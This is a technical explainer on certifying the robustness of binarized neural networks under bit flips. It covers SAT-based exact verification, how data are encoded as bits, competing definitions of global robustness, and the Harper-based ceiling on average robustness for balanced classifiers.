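# Global robustness in Hamming distance and the exact verification of binarized neural networks

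## What are binarized networks, and what does it mean to certify their robustness?

A binarized neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights are +1 or −1 (sometimes 0) and whose neurons each output a single bit. Engineers developed BNNs to save memory and power on small hardware. Because only bits pass between the neurons, the whole network can also be expressed in Boolean logic, which lets a computer prove statements about it without approximating it. Researchers most often try to prove robustness, meaning that a small change to the input does not change the network's answer. For inputs made of bits, the size of a change is usually measured by the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two equally long inputs differ. Most robustness proofs concern one input at a time, while global robustness concerns the whole input space and is harder both to define and to compute.

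### Testing, attacking and certifying

A classifier is a function F that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned image, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. A neural classifier usually computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Classifiers are ordinarily judged by running them on examples held back from training and counting the mistakes. This test is informative about those examples and others like them, but it can easily miss adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered versions of ordinary inputs that receive a different label. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, list fraud detection, malware detection and autonomous driving as areas where an adversary could exploit such inputs.

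An attack is a program that searches for adversarial inputs near a given one. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on the altered input and checking the label. A failed search doesn't show that there are none, because the attack may have missed them. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a "cat-and-mouse game" between attack and defence, in which many defences that had looked successful later failed against attacks designed with them in mind.

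Certifying robustness means proving that no allowed change alters the label, whatever method an attacker uses. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, explain that attacks tend to overestimate how robust a network is, while proofs tend to underestimate it. Binary inputs have only finitely many allowed changes, so one could in principle try them all. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, with about 80 million ways to flip at most three of them and about 2.5 trillion ways to flip at most five.

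Formally, a classifier F is locally robust at an input x with radius k if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ within Hamming distance k of x. The robustness distance r(x) is the smallest number of bit flips that changes the label, so the largest radius that can be certified at x is r(x) − 1. Published definitions differ in which label they compare with the label of x′, and this affects how to read their results. Narodytska and colleagues use the true label of x, so an input the network misclassifies counts as non-robust even with no bits flipped. The definition above uses the network's own label for x, so it also applies to inputs that have no true label.

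A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether this property holds. It is sound if it never reports "robust" when an adversarial input exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. Exact verification, as *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses the term, is both sound and complete. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Typically it computes a bound on how far the scores can move, and if the bound is too loose, it fails to certify an input that is robust.

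In return, incomplete methods are faster. Complete verification is one of a family of problems that no known method solves quickly on every instance. Li and colleagues also cite a result that no fast verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius a complete verifier would certify, unless the whole family has fast methods.

Researchers use "certified" in several ways. Jia and Rinard reserve "certification" for sound but incomplete methods, while Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) call an answer certified when it comes with a proof that a separate program can check. Below, "certify" means to prove by any sound method.

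Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describes the rules of an annual competition for verification tools. A typical instance consists of one network, one input image, one radius and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether "robust" or "violated", gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand, so when two tools disagree, they accept "violated" only if the tool supplies a counterexample that works. Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, whereas a claim of robustness covers every input in the neighbourhood.

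Even verifiers that are exact in theory sometimes wrongly certify a network as robust, usually because of floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic computers use for real numbers. Jia and Rinard explain that exact verifiers for ordinary networks analyse an idealised network and ignore the rounding in the running program. Researchers have used this difference to construct adversarial inputs for networks that such a verifier had certified as robust. The logical form of a BNN contains only bits and whole numbers, which eliminates this source of error, though the verifier can still have bugs.

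### Inside a binarized network

Narodytska and colleagues describe a BNN as a chain of blocks, each of which takes in a vector of bits and puts out another. Within a block, every neuron performs three steps. It first forms a signed sum of its inputs, adding those with weight +1 and subtracting those with weight −1, plus a constant b:

y = a1·x1 + … + an·xn + b, with every weight ai equal to +1 or −1.

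Batch normalization comes next. This is a rescaling that makes training more stable, and it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of y during training together with two learned constants α and γ:

z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ.

Finally, the neuron applies a threshold, outputting +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Their small example has two inputs with weights +1 and −1, b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The first two steps then combine into z = 0.06y + 0.106, where y = x1 − x2 − 0.5. For the inputs (−1, +1), y = −2.5 and z = −0.044, so the neuron outputs −1. For the other three input pairs, z is positive and the neuron outputs +1. The calculation uses real-valued constants, but the neuron as a whole still maps bits to a single bit.

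Unlike the others, the last block computes a signed sum for each label without applying a threshold, and returns the label with the largest sum. (With only two labels, a single thresholded neuron is enough.) The first layer can also differ, because pixel values are usually numbers from 0 to 255. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) split each number into its eight binary digits, took a signed sum for each digit position, and added the eight results with weights 1, 2, 4, ..., 128.

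Some researchers write the bits as −1 and +1 and others as 0 and 1. A linear substitution converts one form to the other, but 0 and 1 correspond directly to "false" and "true" in logic. After training, the batch normalization constants are fixed and only shift the point at which the neuron switches. The neuron can then be written in the compact form that Yang and colleagues use, in which it outputs 1 exactly when w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b ≥ 0, where the inputs are 0 or 1, the weights are +1 or −1, and b is a whole number.

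Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Finding that direction requires the slope of every step in the calculation. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its slope is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Courbariaux and colleagues dealt with this using a straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold unchanged on the forward pass but treats its slope on the backward pass as 1 where the input lies between −1 and 1, and 0 elsewhere.

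The program also keeps a real-valued copy of every weight and uses only the sign of that copy in the forward pass. If the copy is 0.03 and an update subtracts 0.05, the copy becomes −0.02 and the binary weight flips from +1 to −1. A copy at 0.8 would need many such updates before its binary weight flipped. Keeping the copy lets small updates accumulate, which a weight with only two values would not allow. After training, the program saves the binary weights and discards the real ones, as *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021) explains. *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) gives essentially the same forward and backward rules for weights as the original paper did nine years earlier.

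Binarization reduces accuracy, though only slightly on easy tasks. In two sets of experiments, Courbariaux and colleagues reached test errors of 1.40% and 0.96% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They list 0.94% for a comparable network without binarization. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, their errors were 10.15% and 11.40%, against 7.62% for the best ordinary network in their comparison.

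Binarized networks need less memory and simpler circuits. Each weight takes up one bit, whereas an ordinary network often uses 32. A single logic gate, the XNOR gate, can replace each multiplication, because the product of two values from {−1, +1} is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. If p of n pairs agree, the products sum to 2p − n. *DBNN* (2026) presents a circuit for classifying the electrical spikes of nerve cells in which each neuron of the second hidden layer compares 256 bits this way, so 140 agreements would give a sum of 2 × 140 − 256 = 24. The circuit must still count the agreements, however, and *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) points out that on reprogrammable chips this counting takes up resources of its own.

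### Two small examples

Two networks with three input bits are small enough to check by hand. The "majority neuron" is a single neuron that outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1 (x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2). In the compact form, its weights are all +1 and b = −2.

The "parity network" has one hidden layer. Square brackets stand for a bit that is 1 when the condition inside them holds and 0 otherwise. The three hidden neurons are

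- h1 = [x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2]
- h2 = [x1 − x2 − x3 ≥ 0]
- h3 = [−x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 0]

and the output is [h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2]. The first hidden neuron is the majority neuron again.

| x1 x2 x3 | Majority neuron | h1 | h2 | h3 | Parity network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
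| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parity network outputs 1 exactly on 000, 011, 101 and 110, the inputs with an even number of ones. Both networks give label 1 to four of the eight inputs, so label frequency alone does not distinguish them. Flipping any one bit always changes the parity network's label, but it changes the majority neuron's label only in some cases.

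### What a SAT solver does

Listing every input in a table works for the eight inputs here but not for a network with hundreds of input bits. The main method for larger BNNs is a SAT solver, a program that either finds an assignment of true and false to a Boolean formula's variables that makes the formula true, or shows that none exists. The formula is usually written in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of "or" clauses that must all hold. For example, suppose we want to know whether one flip can change the majority neuron's label at 111. An adversarial input x1, x2, x3 would have to keep at least two ones, which gives the clauses (x1 or x2), (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3). It would also have to receive label 0, which means it has at most one 1 and gives (not x1 or not x2), (not x1 or not x3) and (not x2 or not x3). A modern solver guesses, deduces and learns, in a procedure that Jia and Rinard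 describe step by step. Here it might guess that x1 is true. The fourth and fifth clauses then force x2 and x3 to be false, which violates the third. From this conflict the solver learns a new clause, "not x1", and starts again with x1 false. Now the first two clauses force x2 and x3 to be true, which violates the sixth. No guess remains to revise, so the formula has no solution, and the majority neuron is robust at 111 with radius 1.

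Trying all assignments would take 2^n steps for n variables, but learned clauses often let a solver skip almost all of them. 3-SAT, which allows at most three variables per clause, is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that no such method is known and that whether one exists, the P versus NP question, remains open. The exponential-time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, held that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some constant c > 0. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026. The new algorithm, which Lance Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also counts solutions, and its exponent grows like n·log log n/√(log n). For large n, this exponent is smaller than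 any fixed positive multiple of n, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

Narodytska and colleagues were the first to encode an entire deep network exactly as such a formula. Their verifier, like most later ones, checks one input at a time. For the majority neuron, the proof at 111 establishes that 110, 101 and 011 also receive label 1, but not that any of these three is robust. At 110 the label-0 clauses stay the same, but the distance clauses become (x1 or x2), (x1 or not x3) and (x2 or not x3), and the solver finds a solution with x1 true and x2 and x3 false. This is the input 100, which differs from 110 only in the second bit and has label 0.

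The same holds for image classifiers. If a verifier certifies 90 of 100 randomly drawn test images, that is fair evidence of how often it would succeed on new images from the same source. A single certificate of radius k guarantees robustness only near the certified image. An image that differs from it in d bits, with d smaller than k, is robust with radius k − d, because flipping up to k − d more bits stays within the certified neighbourhood. The certificate doesn't guarantee robustness for images k or more bits away, and the next test image is usually much farther away than that.

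## What does a bound in bit flips mean for real data?

A certificate of radius k covers every input within Hamming distance k of the certified one, a set called the Hamming ball of radius k. *BDD4BNN* (2021), a paper presenting a tool for analysing BNNs, defines the ball to include its centre and the inputs at distance exactly k. For example, the ball of radius 1 around 111 consists of 111, 011, 101 and 110.

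With n bits there are n!/(d!(n − d)!) inputs at distance exactly d, one for each choice of d positions to flip. Adding these numbers from d = 0 to d = k gives the size of the ball. For a black-and-white image of 784 bits, the sizes are:

| Radius | Inputs at exactly this distance | Inputs in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 784 | 785 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 307,721 |
| 3 | 80,007,984 | 80,315,705 |

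About 99.6% of the inputs in the radius-3 ball are at distance exactly 3 from its center. Suppose that flipping any one or two bits of the center changed the network's label, but flipping three never did. The network would be extremely fragile there, yet only 0.4% of the ball would be adversarial, and a random sample of 100 inputs from it would probably contain no adversarial ones. The share of adversarial inputs in a ball is therefore weak evidence of how close the nearest one is.

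### Number of changes and size of changes

Outside logic, researchers usually name distances after norms, which are formulas for the length of a vector. The L0 distance counts the positions in which two inputs differ, the L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, and the L∞ distance is the largest single difference. If the inputs consist of zeros and ones, every difference is 0 or 1, so L0 and L1 both equal the Hamming distance. L∞ is of no use on such inputs, because it is 1 for any two different inputs. If the bits are −1 and +1 instead, each flip adds 2 to the L1 distance.

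The three distances can differ on grey-scale images. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (255) gives an L0 distance of 1 but an L1 and an L∞ distance of 255. Brightening all 784 pixels by one grey level gives an L0 and an L1 distance of 784 but an L∞ distance of 1. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses "Hamming distance" in the L0 sense for ordinary networks, so a changed pixel may take any value between black and white. If pixels are limited to 256 grey levels, a single pixel can be changed in 199,920 ways, compared with 784 in a black-and-white image. An L∞ bound of one grey level allows up to 3^784 images, or about 10^374, but none in which a pixel changes by two levels. Neither of these sets of images contains the other, so proving robustness on one does not prove it on the other.

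### How data become bits

A verifier for binary inputs works only on bits, so the meaning of a flip depends on how the data was encoded. Take a feature with eight levels, 0 to 7. The shortest code is a single bit that is 1 when the level reaches a threshold, here 4. A one-hot code has one bit per level, and only the bit for the actual level is 1. A thermometer code has one bit for each level from 1 to 7, and the bit is 1 if the value has reached that level, so the ones fill up from the left. Ordinary binary notation needs three bits.

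| Code | Level 3 | Level 4 | Flips from 3 to 4 | Flips from 0 to 4 | Flips from 4 to 7 | Valid bit patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| One-hot | 00010000 | 00001000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 256 |
| Thermometer | 1110000 | 1111000 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 of 128 |
| Binary | 011 | 100 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 of 8 |

Thresholding is the usual way to make black-and-white images. With a threshold of 128, a pixel that goes from 127 to 128 flips its bit, while one that goes from 128 to 255 does not. Since each pixel has only one bit, a certificate of radius k for the thresholded image covers changes of any size to at most k pixels of the grey original. It can also cover small changes to every pixel. For example, changing each pixel by at most five grey levels can flip only those with values from 123 to 132, so a certificate of radius 2 is enough for an image with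 two such pixels. If more than k pixels are in that range, a certificate of radius k does not cover all such changes.

Thresholding also discards information. Jia and Rinard instead rounded each pixel to one of eleven levels, and their network reached 97.14% test accuracy on MNIST with 18,000 nonzero weights. They compare it with an earlier network of the same architecture, which used thresholded inputs and 20,000 weights and reached 95.2%. Some of the gap may come from other improvements, such as batch normalization in the last layer.

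One-hot codes suit categories without an order, such as occupations. Changing the category flips two bits, one off and one on. A certificate of radius 1 therefore covers no change of category, and certificates of radius 4 and 5 both cover changes to up to two features.

Thermometer codes suit quantities. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses them for the numerical columns of tables about people, such as credit and income records, with at most 20 levels per column. (Its networks are made of two-input logic gates instead of binarized neurons, but they also take bits as input.) A change of d levels flips d bits, so the Hamming distance equals the L1 distance measured in levels. How large a change one level represents depends on the width of the steps. If ages come in five-year steps, going from 39 to 40 flips one bit, as does going from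 35 to 44, but going from 40 to 44 flips none.

Kresse and colleagues allow up to ε flips in each numerical column separately, instead of bounding the total number, and hold the categories fixed. Their version of the Adult income data has three numerical columns, so with ε = 1 an input can differ from the original in up to three bits. In terms of levels, the set of allowed inputs is an L∞ ball.

In ordinary binary notation, the Hamming distance is a poor measure of the size of a change. Changing a pixel from 127 to 128 flips all eight bits, while changing it from 0 to 128 flips only one. Narodytska and colleagues represent whole-number pixel values by bits, but they bound the numerical change of every pixel rather than the number of flips. Their experiments use bounds of 1, 3 and 5 grey levels, and their method accepts any bound expressible as linear constraints, including one on the L1 distance.

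### Excluding invalid codes

Many bit patterns don't represent valid data. Flipping one bit of a one-hot code leaves either no category or two categories selected. In a seven-bit thermometer code, at most two of the seven flips produce another valid code. A verifier that searches all patterns may therefore return a counterexample such as a loan applicant encoded as at least 40 years old but not at least 30. Kresse and colleagues prevent this by adding constraints that admit only valid codes.

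A "robust" verdict is still correct when such constraints are left out, because a proof for all patterns also holds for the valid ones, but a "not robust" verdict may be a false alarm. Averages and counts over all patterns can be much too high or too low. With five one-hot features of eight categories each, only one pattern in about 34 million is valid, so an average that weights all patterns equally reflects almost entirely impossible inputs.

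Jia and Rinard add similar constraints for a different reason, to keep the solver from examining the same pixel value more than once. They write the value as a + t1 + t2 + …, where a is the lowest allowed value and each t is a bit. With four such bits, six patterns represent a + 2, all of them harmless because the network uses only the sum. The clauses "ti or not tj", for every i < j, leave only 1100.

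Narodytska and colleagues also require the altered image to stay within the range of valid pixel values. Even with a bound of three grey levels, a pixel at 254 can rise only to 255.

### Radii that differ by one

Two papers can report different radii for the same network and input. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) measures the robustness distance r(x), which is the distance to the nearest input with the opposite label, and calls an input k-robust if r(x) = k. A 3-robust input has an adversarial input three flips away, so its largest certified radius is 2. If a network gives every input the same label, the paper sets r(x) to infinity, but the largest certified radius is n, the number of bits, because a ball of that radius contains every input.

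In their 2018 version, Ruan and colleagues define the "maximum safe radius" as the largest d for which the open ball of inputs at a distance less than d is safe. The open ball of radius 3 contains only inputs at distances 0, 1 and 2, so the maximum safe radius equals r(x). Their algorithm instead reports r(x) − 1, because it considers changes to one pixel, then two, and so on, and returns t − 1 if the label first changes at t pixels. In the published version, they define the ball by a distance of at most d, which agrees with the algorithm as long as radii are whole numbers. Their upper bounds still follow the open-ball convention. An upper bound of 4 means that changing four pixels is enough for an attack, so an upper bound is never below r(x).

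For the majority neuron at 111, one flip cannot change the label, but two can. Shi and colleagues' measure and the open-ball definition both give 2, while the closed ball and the algorithm give 1. This difference matters because Ruan and colleagues show images that well-trained networks misclassify after only one to three pixels change.

### Which threats the bound covers

A bound on flips suits attacks and faults that affect few parts of an input but may change those parts completely. Ruan and colleagues hypothesize that it is a good proxy for physical attacks that alter a small part of a scene, such as a sticker on a street sign, but none of their experiments involves real objects. Even a patch of 3 by 3 pixels would require a radius of 9. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, a ball of that radius contains about 3 × 10^20 images, nearly all with scattered changes that no sticker could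 produce. *BDD4BNN* offers a region that fits such attacks better, in which only the bits at listed positions may change. For a nine-pixel patch at a known place, that region contains 512 images.

Malware detectors often take a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests access to text messages. Li, Baral and colleagues (2018) therefore use the Hamming distance for Android malware in *HashTran-DNN*. They also require an altered program to remain malicious and to run in the same environment. A Hamming ball limits only the number of flips, so an adversarial input in it may describe a program that no longer works, which would not be a usable attack. A small ball can also leave out attacks that matter. The "mimicry" attack they test, for example, can take many flips because it makes a malicious program resemble a chosen harmless one as closely as possible.

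A bound in bit flips describes storage and transmission errors well, provided they affect the input and not the network's weights. If each of 784 bits flips independently with probability 0.001, at most three flip in about 99.2% of cases, and a certificate of radius 3 covers those cases.

The bound does not model small changes to every pixel, such as slightly different lighting or faint noise across the image. It also counts some barely noticeable changes as large. Moving a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall sideways by one pixel flips about 40 bits, 20 along each edge. But a few flips may change what an image depicts, and a robustness certificate would then guarantee that the network keeps a label that is now wrong. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle this kind of failure.

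### What people notice

Ruan and colleagues support the use of L0 by citing a study of human perception with 349 participants. By their account, nearly everyone recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels changed, and 90% of people did when fewer than 14.29% were changed. They convert these limits into 44 and 112 pixels for MNIST, and 57 and 146 for CIFAR-10.

The figures come from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which tested only MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 numbers are therefore percentages applied to a different image size and were not tested on photographs. The 349 people took part in several experiments, and 184 of them judged 1,707 images with varying numbers of changed pixels. When fewer than 14.29% of the pixels were changed, participants recognised 95% of the images as digits and named 90% correctly. Above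 that threshold, they named 71% correctly. A separate group of 74 people recognised 97.4% of unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. The 90% is a share of images, not of people, and it pools all images below the threshold, including those with far fewer than 112 changed pixels. The written account of the experiment does not mention the 5.61% limit.

Another experiment by Papernot and colleagues varied how strongly each pixel changed, which L0 does not measure. Participants named about 90% of the digits correctly when the changes were as strong as possible, but did about as well as they did on the original digits when the changes were at most 70% of the full range.

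These results make it plausible that changing a handful of pixels rarely stops people from reading a digit. The radii of 1 to 3 in the table of ball sizes are far below 112. But the attack changed pixels to mislead a network, not people. To mislead people, someone could turn a 1 into a 7 by adding a short bar of perhaps 20 pixels, well within the 112-pixel limit.

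## What can it mean to be robust over the whole input space, and how much robustness is possible?

The most direct definition of global robustness requires local robustness at every input, meaning that F(x) = F(x′) whenever x and x′ are within Hamming distance k of each other. No classifier that uses two or more labels satisfies this, even for k = 1. Every usable definition is therefore weaker, and which networks count as robust depends on the definition.

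### The one-flip obstacle

If two inputs a and b have different labels and differ in d positions, flipping those positions one at a time turns a into b in d steps. The label must change at some step. The inputs just before and after that step are one flip apart and have different labels, so r(x) = 1 for both. For the majority neuron, one such walk is 000, 001, 011, 111, with labels 0, 0, 1, 1. The fragile pair is 001 and 011.

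The same problem arises for networks with real-valued inputs, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between two labels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, and Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, both reject the direct definition for this reason.

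The walk proves that fragile inputs exist, but not that they are common. For the AND of 784 bits, which outputs 1 only if every bit is 1, r(x) = 1 only for the all-ones input and the 784 inputs with a single zero. The other inputs, nearly 2^784 of them, need at least two flips to change the output.

### Weaker definitions

The table lists the main definitions of global robustness for binary inputs. In it, x and x′ are any two inputs within k bit flips of each other.

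| Definition | Measure or requirement |
|---|---|
| Model robustness | The average of r(x) over all 2^n inputs |
| Test-set average | The average of r(x) over a test set T |
| Fragile share | The fraction of all inputs with r(x) ≤ k |
| Confidence-based, asymmetric | If the network is confident at x, then F(x) = F(x′) |
| Confidence-based, symmetric | If it is confident at both x and x′, then F(x) = F(x′) |
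| Bounded score change | The scores s(x) and s(x′) differ by at most δ |
| Abstention | If the system gives an answer at x, then F(x) = F(x′) |

Shi and colleagues introduced model robustness under that name. For the majority neuron, the parity network and the AND of three bits (a neuron that outputs 1 when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 3), r(x) depends only on the number of ones in x:

| Ones in x | Number of inputs | r(x), parity | r(x), majority | r(x), AND |
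|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all 8 | | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.625 |

Large distances raise an average wherever they occur, and the average does not show how the distances are spread across inputs. For example, the AND of six bits has a model robustness of about 3.02, but seven of its 64 inputs can change label with a single flip, while the all-zeros input needs six.

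The fragile share shows how robustness varies across inputs. For k = 1 it is 100% for parity, 75% for majority and 50% for AND. A single value doesn't show how far beyond k the other inputs lie, so its value is needed at several radii. Those values also determine model robustness, the average of r(x), which equals the share of inputs with r(x) > 0, plus the share with r(x) > 1, and so on. For AND this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 1.625.

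Ruan and colleagues instead define global robustness as an average over a test set. They look for an altered copy of the whole test set in which every label has changed and the average number of changed pixels is as small as possible. Since each image can change independently, this minimum is the average of the individual distances, and with a single image it reduces to local robustness. A network scores well on this measure if it is robust on realistic inputs, but the score provides no guarantee for any input outside the test set.

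Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen keep the "for all inputs" form but restrict it to inputs where the network is confident. They measure confidence by the winning label's score lead over the runner-up. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a label if no allowed change alters that label on any input where its lead is at least δ. The smallest such δ describes the network as a whole. The definition works for any kind of change, including bit flips. A targeted version prohibits only selected misclassifications, so a designer could allow changes that turn the label "dog" into "cat" but prohibit those that turn it into "truck".

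For the majority neuron, we can use the distance between x1 + x2 + x3 and 1.5 as the confidence. It is 1.5 at 000 and 111 and 0.5 at the other six inputs. If we require robustness only at inputs with confidence above 1, the neuron is robust with radius 1, because flipping one bit of 000 or 111 doesn't change the label. It is not robust with radius 2, because flipping two bits of 111 can give 100, which has a different label.

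Athavale and colleagues call this the asymmetric form, because the network has to be confident on only one of the two inputs, and they consider it too strict. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. If the operator discards every answer below 80%, the change does little harm. Their symmetric form therefore counts a violation only if the network is confident in both answers. The majority neuron meets it even with radius 2, because the two inputs on which it is confident are three flips apart.

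For binary inputs, the asymmetric property with radius k implies the symmetric one with radius 2k. If two confident inputs with different labels were at most 2k bit flips apart, some input on a shortest path between them would be within k flips of both. The asymmetric property would then give that input both labels, which is impossible.

Confidence-based definitions hold trivially for any network if the threshold is higher than any confidence the network reaches. The effect of a threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all scores changes no label but doubles Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's δ. Athavale and colleagues convert scores to percentages with the softmax function. With two labels, a lead of 1 then gives 73% confidence and a lead of 2 gives 88%, so if the threshold is 80%, doubling the scores would make the requirement apply to an input with a lead of 1.

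Another approach ignores labels and limits how much the scores can change. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that a chosen output differ by at most δ between any two nearby inputs. This suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic should lead to similar commands. It is less informative for classifiers, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out, because a tiny change in scores can still alter the label. For example, each flip changes the sum x1 + x2 + x3 by exactly 1 whether the neuron's threshold is 2 (majority) or 3 (AND), so the bound is the same for both functions.

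A bound on how fast scores change becomes useful for guaranteeing labels when the system may decline to answer. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, write that "no useful classifier can be robust everywhere" and certify individual outputs instead. For each pair of labels, their program computes a limit L on how fast the difference between the two scores can change anywhere in the input space. It certifies an output for distance e if the winning label's score exceeds every other label's score by more than e times the L for that pair. They use Euclidean distance, so flipping k 0/1 inputs moves the input by √k. A certificate for distance 1.58, a value they use on MNIST, therefore covers at most two flips.

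A system that never answers would satisfy this definition, so the guarantee means little unless we also know what share of inputs the system answers. Tobler and colleagues report the percentage of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies, so needless refusals lower the score. With a required radius of 1, the majority neuron could answer for two of its eight inputs and the parity network for none.

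### Why lopsided functions score well

The AND of three bits has an average robustness distance of 1.625, compared with 1.25 for the majority neuron, even though the AND returns 0 on seven of the eight inputs. The gap grows with the number of bits. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prove that the average for the AND of k bits is k/2 + 2^(−k). An input has k/2 zeros on average, and all of its zeros must flip before the output becomes 1. For 784 bits, the average distance is 392 flips. A function that always returns the same label scores even higher, because Shi and colleagues define its robustness as infinite.

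Training can produce such a function by accident. Diochnos and colleagues ran a classic algorithm that learns AND functions of up to 100 bits from random examples. It starts with the AND of all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in an example labeled 1. If the true function is the AND of 20 or more bits, examples labeled 1 are so rare that the training set of about 7,000 almost never contains one. The algorithm then returns the AND of all 100 bits, whose average robustness distance is 50. But if the true function is the AND of 20 bits, flipping about 10 bits on average is enough to reach an input that the learned function gets wrong.

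The two numbers differ because r(x) counts flips until the label changes, even if the new label is correct. The usual definitions compare the network's label for an altered input x′ with either the network's label for x or the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing it with the true label of x′, because only this comparison guarantees that the network is wrong about the altered input. By that standard, a network that computes parity correctly is infinitely robust. Its model robustness is 1.00, the lowest possible value, but a network with a higher value would get parity wrong on some inputs.

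It is therefore fair to compare the robustness of two networks only if they split the inputs in similar proportions. The natural case to study is a balanced function, which assigns each of two labels to exactly half of all inputs.

### The ceiling for balanced functions

Let A be the set of inputs with label 1 and B the set with label 0, each containing 2^(n−1) inputs. Write N_t(B) for the set of inputs within t flips of some member of B, including B itself. An input in A has r(x) > t exactly when it lies outside N_t(B), so 2^n − |N_t(B)| inputs in A do. Adding these counts for t = 0, 1, 2, … gives the sum of r(x) over A, by the same rule that gave 1.625 for AND. The same holds with A and B exchanged. Maximising model robustness therefore means making the neighbourhoods of both sets as small as possible.

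Harper solved this problem in 1966. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes* (2018) presents his theorem as the bit-string counterpart of the fact that a ball in ordinary space has the smallest surface for its volume. Among all sets of inputs the same size as a given Hamming ball, the ball has the fewest inputs just outside it. Räty (2018) explains in *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* that the result extends from one flip to t flips because the neighbourhood of an optimal set is also optimal for its size, so one can apply the theorem repeatedly.

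For odd n, a ball of radius (n − 1)/2 contains exactly half of all inputs. The other half is a ball of the same radius, centred on the input obtained by flipping every bit of the first centre. Both neighbourhoods are then as small as possible. If the centres are the all-zeros and all-ones inputs, this split is the majority function.

With three bits, the majority neuron gives label 0 to the inputs in B = {000, 001, 010, 100}. N_1(B) contains every input except 111, and N_2(B) contains all eight. The sum of r(x) over A is therefore (8 − 4) + (8 − 7) = 5. B contributes another 5, so the average over all inputs is 10/8 = 1.25. In the parity network, every input is within one flip of either half, so each half contributes only 4 and the average is 1.00.

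For larger odd n, an input with w ones needs |w − n/2| + 1/2 flips to change the majority. Averaging over all inputs gives the ceiling

n · C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^n + 1/2,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. This is approximately √(n/2π) + 1/2. The exact value is 1.25 for 3 bits, 2.07 for 15, 6.88 for 255 and 11.67 for 783.

If n is even, no ball contains exactly half of the inputs. Räty's description of the optimal sets implies that one best split is then a majority vote that ignores one bit, so 784 bits have the same ceiling as 783. For black-and-white 28 by 28 images, changing the output of a balanced classifier therefore takes at most about 11.7 flips on average over all images, or 1.5% of the pixels. The ceiling grows with the square root of n, so four times as many pixels would only about double it.

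The limit also applies to many classifiers with more than two labels. If a digit classifier assigned each of the ten digits to a tenth of all images, merging the digits into two groups of five would give a balanced function with two labels. Merging labels never decreases r(x), so the original classifier's average r(x) cannot exceed 11.7 either.

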